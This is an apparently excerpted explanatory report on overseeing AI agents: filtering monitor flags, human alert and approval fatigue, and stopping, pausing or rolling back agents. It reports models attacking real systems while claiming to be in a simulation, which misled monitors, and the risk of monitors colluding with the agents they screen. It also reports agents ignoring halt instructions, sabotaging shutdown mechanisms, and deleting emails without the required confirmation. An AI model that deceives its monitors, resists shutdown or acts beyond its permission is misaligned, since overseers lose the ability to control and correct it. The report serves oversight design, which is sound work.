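Very little of what the monitors flag reaches a human. In the system Anthropic described in April, filters remove 95% of the flags from the prompt-reading monitor. A model then summarises the rest in several layers, and about 30 transcript summaries a week go to a researcher. Across the whole system, researchers review about 50 transcripts a week by hand. If they find something strange, they report it on Anthropic's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. A serious case can lead them to reverse the agent's actions, search for similar ones or change how the company trains its models.

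In the illustrative fleet, a 1% flag rate would produce 288 flags a day, and filtering would leave about 14. That is far more manageable, provided the filter removes the right ones. To test this, Anthropic hid the five transcripts from its internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four passed the filter. Five transcripts is a small sample, and the company regularly changes its filters without measuring whether they discard more real problems than before.

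In two real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filtering stage focused on a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour, such as sabotaging safety research. Accidental deletion wasn't one of them, even though it clearly went against what the users wanted.

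Summaries can also mislead the people who do receive them. "The agent read a configuration file and uploaded the summary to a file-sharing site" could accurately describe what the notes agent did overnight, but it omits that the file held a cloud key. A score leaves out even more. A 4 out of 7 might mean a moderate problem is almost certain or that there is a small chance of a disaster, and those call for different responses. Reviewers need a link from each summary to the original events, and time to read them.

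Reviewers can also dismiss correct flags as false positives. Anthropic found that this had happened with some automated warnings about faulty training environments, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Showing the monitor the agent's reasoning might help, since a model may write down a bad plan before acting on it. Anthropic tested how much it helps by running its monitors on the transcripts of three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security tests.

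| Model | Actions that auto mode would have denied | What the after-the-fact monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions, or about 50% with the reasoning removed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation. The monitor treated this claim as true and the attack as permitted, although the same transcript contained clear evidence that the systems were real. Removing Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript made the monitor far more effective. For the internal research model, however, only the reasoning revealed the problem, and the monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls or their results.

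Neither showing the monitor the agent's reasoning nor hiding it works every time. An operator could run the monitor both ways and raise an alert if either version flags something, but this would use more computing and produce more false alarms. Anthropic has added another after-the-fact classifier aimed at incidents like these, and plans to make its main monitor harder to mislead. It also reports that its new real-time classifier reliably catches this behaviour. However, Anthropic built that classifier after the first incidents came to light, so those incidents don't test how it would handle something unfamiliar.

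### Whether monitor and agent share blind spots

Anthropic mostly uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models. A monitor might collude with another model by deliberately overlooking its bad behaviour. Models with similar training might also make the same mistakes, so a monitor could approve an action for the same bad reason that the agent took it.

Anthropic's evidence against collusion between monitors and the agents they screen includes tens of hours that researchers spent reading transcripts from training and behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores, and found few important cases that the scoring models had missed. The company also set up situations in which a misaligned monitor might want to ignore bad behaviour by a copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. The random samples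 are better evidence than the staged situations, which were few, probably not very realistic, and graded mostly by another Claude model.

Shared mistakes are harder to rule out, but they seem to depend on what a model reads as well as how its developers trained it. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its incident one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. A copy of the same model can therefore notice those signs even when the agent explained them away, at least if the copy hasn't read the agent's explanation first.

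Combining different kinds of detector helps. In its work on classifiers, Anthropic found that a probe of the model's internal activations and a separate classifier reading the text each caught things the other missed. A firewall log is even more independent, because it records a connection to an outside host regardless of either model's output.

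## Alert fatigue and approval fatigue: evidence on human attention

Even with well-designed alerts and monitors, someone has to read the output and decide what to do. In the illustrative fleet, one person does this all night. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch over machines and have described several ways their attention fails.

### Four ways attention fails

Alert fatigue in the narrow sense begins with false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If the fleet's operator did the same with the detector whose precision is 8.6%, they would follow up about one alert in twelve and, unless the real alerts looked different from the false ones, would miss more than 90% of the harmful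 calls the detector had caught.

Vigilance can decline even without false alarms. In a study published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. An operator who watches a status screen for a whole shift has a similar task.

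People can also accept a machine's judgement too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Someone with this bias may follow wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, an operator might see `healthy` beside the notes agent and never query its records. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

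The last effect is loss of skill. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators get less practice as automated systems become more capable, so they are least prepared when a system fails and they have to take over. An operator who hasn't investigated an agent by hand for six months may read every alert carefully and still not know how to respond.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Cutting the fleet's alerts from 291 a day to six would make each alert more believable. But the operator would wait four hours on average between alerts, which is the kind of quiet watch in which vigilance declines and skills go unused.

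### Refineries, railways, clinics and security teams

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is a standard example of an alarm system failing when operators needed it. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes "a barrage of alarms for five hours" before the explosion. According to the regulator's investigation, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, about one every two and a half seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the control system showed a shut control valve as open, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

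Even operators who trusted the alarms completely could not have read them at that speed, so Milford Haven is better evidence of overload than of alert fatigue in the narrow sense.

Process industries now have numerical targets for alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects them from the standards IEC 62682 and ISA 18.2 and from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users.

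| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in stable conditions | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. About 5% of alarms should have the highest of three priorities. The figures in the table draw on the third edition of EEMUA's guide; the fourth is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

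Actual alarm rates can be far higher. *Alarm management*, a page on Human Factors 101, a website about people's role in industrial safety, says that investigators at the oil company Esso once counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

The fleet's 291 alerts a day are just over two every ten minutes, which the table rates as poor. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fleet would have 31 alerts a day and easily meet the target, but more than 90% of them would still be false. The targets assume that engineers have already removed alarms that need no response, in line with HSE's principle that every alarm should be useful and have a defined response. An operator who adopts only the numerical limit could meet it and still learn to ignore the alerts.

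False or unimportant alarms seem to have contributed to a train collision in Washington, DC, in 2009. A faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train. The control system generated alerts about such circuits, but there were about 8,000 a week, or one every 76 seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that alarms at that rate would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers.

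Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received in a patient visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. However, responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, and seeing more patients made no difference. This suggests that the clinicians were reacting to clutter and repetition rather than gradually becoming less responsive to alerts in general. The study was observational, so other differences between visits may explain part of the result.

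Security analysts have a related problem with false alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviews with 21. Many of the alarms that participants called false were correct detections of legitimate behaviour, such as an administrator running an unusual but authorised script. An agent that reads a cloud key to deploy a website would raise the same kind of alarm. The study is small, and it reports analysts' opinions rather than measuring how many attacks they missed.

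There is also some direct evidence of skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using AI to spot growths. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The decline came within months, much sooner than one might expect for experienced specialists, though the patients and workload may also have changed.

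### How people answer agents' permission requests

Agents that ask before acting also demand people's attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. An agent usually keeps working if someone ignores an alert about it, but it stops if they ignore its permission request. This gives people an incentive to click "approve", since that is the quickest way to resume the work.

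Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure was 93%, though the two may not come from comparable samples. About 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Among active command-line users, 43% have written rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

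Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would notice a dangerous request, which approval rates alone don't show. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

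From the published counts, it is possible to work out how much the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this test, requiring a person to approve every action after auto mode had approved it would have stopped 943 commands in total, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused a planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why 83% of testers approved the command near the start. Some may not have read it, and others may not have understood it. If the researchers didn't choose when to plant the command at random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

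These testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so real users may well do better. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions have started in auto mode by default, instead of asking about each action.

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

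Careful reading doesn't help much if the approval request is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

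### How approval changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, as an earlier section described. Their reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring for security. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). These users were paying attention mostly to whether the work was going well, so they would have little reason to interrupt an agent that did its job properly while also copying a key elsewhere.

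Experience also changes how people review the code that agents write. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to public software projects during the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

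Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because people who trusted the code more could still have inspected it just as closely. But better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, so the drop in comments is weak evidence for habituation over trust. The study didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during those months. Even the later approval rate was far below the 97% for permission prompts.

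Reviewing code is a different task from approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A reviewer could correctly approve every line of a change without learning that the agent had uploaded a password while writing it.

### When approving almost everything makes sense

A high approval rate can be appropriate. If only one call in 9,600 is harmful, as in the fleet, almost every approval is correct. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they save their attention for decisions where they are more likely to disagree.

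If each prompt takes five seconds and people catch 13.6% of harmful calls, as the testers did, then at the fleet's base rate they would catch one harmful call for about every 70,600 prompts, which would take 98 hours. That is worthwhile only if stopping the call prevents more than 98 hours' worth of damage. If the harness prompted people only about the riskiest 1% of calls, and these included all the harmful ones, each catch would take about an hour.

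It can be reasonable to approve routine requests quickly, and quick approvals often suggest that the software shouldn't have asked. Most agent actions also seem reversible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The argument has limits, though. It relies on average risk, and an attacker who plants a prompt injection can make current requests much more dangerous than past ones. The person who saves time by approving quickly is often not the one harmed by a mistake, especially when an agent handles customers' data. A 3% rejection rate also doesn't show whether users rejected the right requests.

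Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work, and a model graded the harm. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who approve actions by hand stop most of the harmful ones.

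### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these problems come from the way companies design agents. An agent's user usually has to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so the user relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The paper also argues that as the agent does more of the tasks, the user gets less practice and becomes worse at judging the agent's work.

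They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and use them to train later models. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could make agents better at producing such summaries without anyone intending it, which would encourage even less scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the user has to keep in mind. They accept that better explanations and records would help, but argue that no interface can solve the problem of a tired reviewer at the end of a long session.

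The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others. Interviews with developers support the claim about shortcuts, and Anthropic's experiment shows how little people may notice. The evidence for lost skill comes mostly from other kinds of work. One cited study measured brain activity while people wrote essays with AI, which is a very different task from supervising an agent. The colonoscopy results are more relevant because they measure how well experts do a job that AI had been helping with, but no comparable study has followed agent operators over months. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction that nobody has yet measured.

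*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents often have to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they can barely control. Automated review avoids fatigue, but it also gives people less practice at making approval decisions, which is Bainbridge's concern.

### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments, in one of the few published cases of people wrongly rejecting AI-safety flags. A training environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring that a model practises on, and a badly designed one may reward the model for cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and each flagged environment needed a human decision. The company stopped changing its environments for about a month in April and flagged more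 than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating.

The dismissals are direct evidence about how people review flags, but only indirect evidence about how they supervise live agents. The reviewers were judging whether a reusable task was sound, not whether to stop an action in progress, and they had different information and pressures from those of a live operator. Anthropic doesn't report how many correct flags they dismissed or why. Possible causes include fatigue, unclear criteria and pressure to keep training on schedule.

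The case shows a problem with measuring a detector by reviewers' decisions. Suppose the fleet's detector raises 31 alerts a day, of which 2.7 are real, and the reviewer wrongly dismisses one real alert each day. The detector's measured precision falls from 8.6% to about 5%. The operator may then raise the threshold to reduce the supposed false alarms and miss more real events.

### Which remedies have measured effects

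Critical monitor alarms fell by 43% on a unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital after staff adjusted the default alarm settings and trained nurses to tailor them to each patient (Graham and Cvach, 2010, *Monitor alarm fatigue*). The study compared only that unit before and after the changes, and it counted alarms but not missed emergencies.

Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants either were asked to approve each action, decided only the cases a model passed to them, or set their own rules in advance for categories such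 as spending money.

| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model passes on doubtful actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model showed people all seven unrequested actions and filtered out eight harmless actions. This raised the share of prompts that people should have refused from 39% to 70%, yet they blocked no more actions than when they saw every prompt. The session was short, so they may not have been tired enough to benefit from fewer prompts.

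Standing rules did worse, largely because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the software asked them about. Yan estimates that standing rules blocked a share of unrequested actions about 20 percentage points lower than requiring approval for every action did (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also didn't reliably save time, because they took so long to set up. Participants felt equally in control under all three methods, which is a reason not to judge a permission system by its users' ratings.

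Planted test cases can measure attention directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output, and giving reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss one. Anthropic's experiment used essentially this method and showed how low detection can be, but it didn't test whether telling people about their misses makes them more careful. Getting a precise estimate would also take a long time. If the fleet's reviewers saw one planted alert a day and caught 24 of 30 in a month, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. The operator also has to mark each test clearly in the records afterwards, or an investigator may mistake it for a real attack.

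*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends judging oversight by how many problems people detect, how well they intervene and how much effort it takes, not by whether an approval button exists. Software could also track whether someone's reviews are getting faster while their approval rate stays the same. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and people who know the software times them can wait before clicking.

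Good evidence supports breaks and rotation for monitoring in which little happens. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests largely avoided the decline in detection. Such evidence is still lacking for supervising agents. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating code reviewers but didn't test it, and a new reviewer may lack the context to notice that something is wrong. The fleet has only one operator on shift, so trying this would require at least one more person.

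Explanations are less reliable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% of respondents said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions, but a fluent explanation can make a bad action look acceptable. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that make people think first, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did. Participants liked the designs less, which may be one reason few products include them. The task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals, so the effect size may be quite different for security decisions.

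Requiring reasons works on a similar principle, since reviewers must explain in writing why an alert is harmless before closing it. None of these studies measured whether this helps reviewers catch more harmful agent actions. At a minute each, writing reasons would take half an hour a day for 31 alerts and almost five hours for 291, and reviewers under that pressure would probably start pasting the same sentence every time. It makes more sense to require reasons only for dismissing the most serious alerts, and to have a second person check a random sample. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing flags on its training environments, but has not yet published results.

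## Stopping, pausing and restricting an agent after an alert

Suppose the operator reads the page about the notes agent, checks the records and concludes that the alert is real. The operator must then decide how to interrupt the agent, which is still running. A mild measure may let the harm continue, but a drastic one can destroy useful work and evidence.

### What each measure stops

The main options, from mildest to most drastic, are:

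| Measure | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to stop | Further work, if the model complies | Everything, if it doesn't |
| Pause it | New turns of the agent's loop | Calls under way, scripts, sub-agents |
| Narrow its permissions | Calls to the tools the operator removes | Other tools, including a shell that can do the same job |
| Quarantine it | New assignments and contact with other systems, if other software enforces the label | The agent's process |
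| Revoke its credentials | New requests that use those credentials | Local work, open sessions, other keys |
| Cut its network access | Contact with outside systems, usually including the model | Local scripts, and orders that other systems have already received |
| End the process | The agent's loop | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs |
| Undo its changes | Nothing; it repairs past damage | The agent, which may make the same changes again |

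A more drastic measure isn't always more effective. If an operator ends the agent's process, a system such as Kubernetes normally restarts it, so the agent may be running again within seconds. Revoking the cloud key barely affects an agent that summarises notes, but it is the only measure here that makes a stolen copy of the key useless.

Control is also divided between companies. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. A halt at any one of them is partial. If the model provider stops responding, the harness may still carry out instructions it has already received, and if the operator blocks one tool, the agent may find another route. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that Britain's National Cyber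 Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advises that emergency controls may need to stop the agent's own processes and also cut its network access and its link to the model.

### A remote stop, step by step

Toruk's BekchiAI platform lets an operator stop, pause, resume or revoke an agent from a dashboard. If the notes agent's software checks for commands once a minute, at 15 seconds past, and the operator clicks "stop" at 02:30:00, the software receives the command at 02:30:15 at the earliest.

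1. At 02:30:00 the server stores the command as `pending`. The agent carries on as before.
2. At 02:30:15 the software polls the server and collects the command, which becomes `delivered`.
3. The software ends the run and sends an acknowledgement, and the server marks the command `applied`.

The platform records the time of each change, so the operator can see where a command is stuck. When Toruk tried this during a benchmark run, the agent stopped within one polling cycle.

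The method works only if the agent's software cooperates, and Toruk acknowledges that an agent that cannot reach the channel cannot be controlled. The command would stay `pending` while the agent kept working if the network failed, an attacker blocked the server's address, or the operator cut all of the agent's network access before sending the command. If the software polls only between steps, a shell command that takes an hour could delay the stop by an hour. The agent's software reports the `applied` status itself, so the operator should check it against another source, such as the cloud provider's log.

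### Requests and enforced stops

Asking the model to stop is even less reliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and, after their first or second command, told them to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept going in all 40 trials. They never mentioned the message when it appeared in a command's output, and although they always acknowledged it when it appeared in the conversation, they finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its trials. All three models are old, and newer ones may comply more often.

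Munirathinam tested six models to compare asking agents to stop with forcing them to stop. Agents stopped by themselves in 23% of runs, while a harness that ended the loop when it detected the halt message stopped all 120 runs. The harness's design nearly guarantees this result, which is a good reason to use it.

A similar failure happened outside the laboratory in February 2026. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting on her inbox. The agent deleted hundreds of emails without doing so, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer and kill every process on it.

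Models sometimes ignore an instruction to stop, and sometimes actively resist it. Perez cites contrived experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, and a benchmark of more realistic situations in which models resisted about 16% of the time. But a model can only resist through actions that the harness executes, so an operator who controls the harness, the credentials or the network can stop the agent without the model's cooperation.

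An agent can also obey a shutdown command from someone who has no authority to give it. In another case Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed their instructions to shut down, delete its files and hand over its administrative rights. A stop channel therefore has to verify who is sending the command.

An enforced stop relies on something the agent can't alter, such as a firewall, a cloud provider that rejects the agent's key, or security software on its machine. CrowdStrike began selling such a tool in November 2026. It shuts down the agent, prevents it from being relaunched and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. An executive at the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

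Time limits can restrict an agent that loses contact. Hong (2026), in *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, describes a system that gives the program running an agent a lease on each task, with an expiry time. On protected routes, the system checks the lease before it lets a tool act. If leases were short and needed regular renewal, an agent that lost contact would soon lose its authority, whereas with polling it would carry on. However, a failure of the lease server would then halt the whole fleet.

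### Work that continues after a stop

Software may report that an agent has stopped while one of its actions is still under way. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. In all six, at least one kind of tool call could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

Pausing for approval had a similar gap. Suppose an agent asks to issue a refund and send an email in the same step, and only the refund needs approval. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the email went out while the person was still deciding about the refund. If the email said the refund was on its way, the customer would already have been told so even if the person then rejected it. Live models triggered the problem in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks designed to bring it out. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their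 changes one at a time, so the problem is probably much rarer in ordinary use.

Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through. It holds actions during a pause and refuses them after a cancellation, and it adds about a millisecond to each action. It blocked every failure in the tests, but only for actions routed through it. A script with its own network connection would bypass the program unless the operating system forced the script's traffic through it.

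Other work can outlast the agent entirely:

- **Sub-agents** may run as separate processes, or on other machines, and keep going when the agent that started them ends.
- **Scheduled jobs** belong to the operating system or a cloud service. If the notes agent scheduled an upload for 04:00, the upload will run whether or not the agent still exists.
- **Copied credentials** work from anywhere until somebody revokes them. If several agents share a key, revoking it interrupts all of them. An adviser in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommends a separate key for each agent, so that a company can tell which one is responsible if a key starts running up charges.
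- **Half-finished changes** can be worse than finished ones. If an operator stops a scheduling agent just after it cancels a patient's appointment, the patient has no appointment at all.

After stopping an agent, the operator may not know whether its last action happened. Hong notes that an outside service can complete a request while the agent's software is still waiting for confirmation. If the agent makes payments, somebody has to ask the bank whether the last payment went through.

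Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which a company tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. It advises testing agents as a team, which would help reveal sub-agents that are still running. A drill could also include a harmless scheduled job, to see whether anyone finds it.

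### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, such as its conversation, files and place in the task. Rolling back means restoring an earlier checkpoint. This works well for files on the agent's own machine, but the operator has to choose the right checkpoint. If the harness saved one at 02:13:30, just after the notes agent opened the document with hidden instructions, restoring that checkpoint would bring the instructions back.

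Restoring an agent from a checkpoint doesn't undo its actions in outside systems, and can lead it to repeat them. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers money and is then restored from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again. Banks normally detect duplicate payments by their reference number, but the model generates a new number, so the bank accepts the second payment. The paper proposes logging irreversible actions separately and checking that log after every restore. It also warns that a restored agent may regain permissions it had already used up.

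For outside systems, the alternative is compensation, which means taking a new action to cancel out an earlier one, such as refunding a payment. Database engineers described this approach, the saga pattern, in 1987. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply it to agents. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of what its agents have done, and a dedicated agent works backwards through the list.

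Compensation is harder when several agents share a system. If one agent changes a customer's address and another ships a parcel there, restoring the old address doesn't bring the parcel back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. *ACRFence* lists cases in which the undo function in Cursor, a coding tool, reversed the work of unrelated agents.

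Some effects of an agent's actions cannot be undone. Nobody can unsend an email, make a stranger forget a customer's medical details or recover a deleted file that had no backup. These effects may also harm someone other than the user. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user, and could not reverse the change.

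Researchers have done little work on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back.

### From alert to effective stop

The notes agent makes one call every two minutes, so delays in stopping it are easy to count in calls. Suppose the agent contacts the unfamiliar host at 02:19:40, and the operator, who is away from the screen, receives a page 20 seconds later. The operator takes five minutes to acknowledge the page and 12 to investigate. Company policy requires a manager's permission to stop an agent, and getting it takes another ten minutes. The stop command then waits up to a minute for the agent's next poll.

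| Time | What happens | Calls started since the page |
|---|---|---|
| 02:20:00 | The alert system pages the operator | 0 |
| 02:25:00 | The operator acknowledges | 2 |
| 02:37:00 | The operator finishes investigating and calls the manager | 8 |
| 02:47:00 | The manager agrees, and the operator sends the command | 13 |
| 02:48:00 | The agent's software collects it and starts no new calls | 14 |
| 02:48:30 | The last call, already under way, finishes | 14 |

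The agent starts 14 calls after the page, only one of them while the command is being delivered, so faster polling would help very little. If the operator could pause the agent without asking permission after looking at the alert for one minute, the pause would take effect by 02:27:00 and the agent would start only three calls after the page. If the agent had five sub-agents working at the same rate, they would together start about 84 calls under the full process and about 18 with the quick pause.

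Neither version protects the cloud key, which may have left the company at 02:19:40. The operator should replace it immediately, before finishing the investigation, because somebody else may already be using it. Only a check that held the network connection before it was made could have kept the key inside the company.

### Who may stop an agent

The ten-minute wait for the manager is a policy choice. The NCSC advises organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, but Perez points out that it doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence.

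After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A company that uses AI agents could similarly let the on-call person pause any agent and replace any exposed key, and require the agent owner's approval only for measures that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the agent or rolling back its work.

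The authority to stop an agent is of little use without a working way to stop it. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. In incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity to stop the agent rather than the legal authority.

Software can also act before anyone reviews the alert, as Anthropic's real-time classifier does. Let *p* be the alert's precision, *L* the extra loss that an immediate stop prevents if the alert is real, and *C* the cost of stopping an innocent agent. An automatic stop is worthwhile on average if:

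*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

For an automatic stop to be justified, *L* has to be at least about 11 times *C* at the 8.6% precision calculated earlier, but only slightly larger than *C* at 48%. Automatic stops therefore suit fast, irreversible harm, such as a large payment or data leaving the company, and become easier to justify as *C* falls.

Pausing an agent instead of ending its process is the simplest way to reduce *C*. The detector with 8.6% precision raises about 29 false alerts a day. If each one paused an agent for 20 minutes, the fleet would lose just under ten of its 960 daily agent-hours, or 1%. If each one ended a process and erased four hours of work, the fleet would lose about 115 agent-hours, or 12%. These averages don't show the worst cases, such as an interruption in the middle of moving a database.

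Staff may also start bypassing a system that stops their agents too often, the security company Check Point argues in ETN's Finnish-language article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. It recommends stopping hijacked agents automatically, but steering overeager ones towards a safer way to do the task. In its own laboratory tests, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without protection, though Check Point has a commercial interest in that result.

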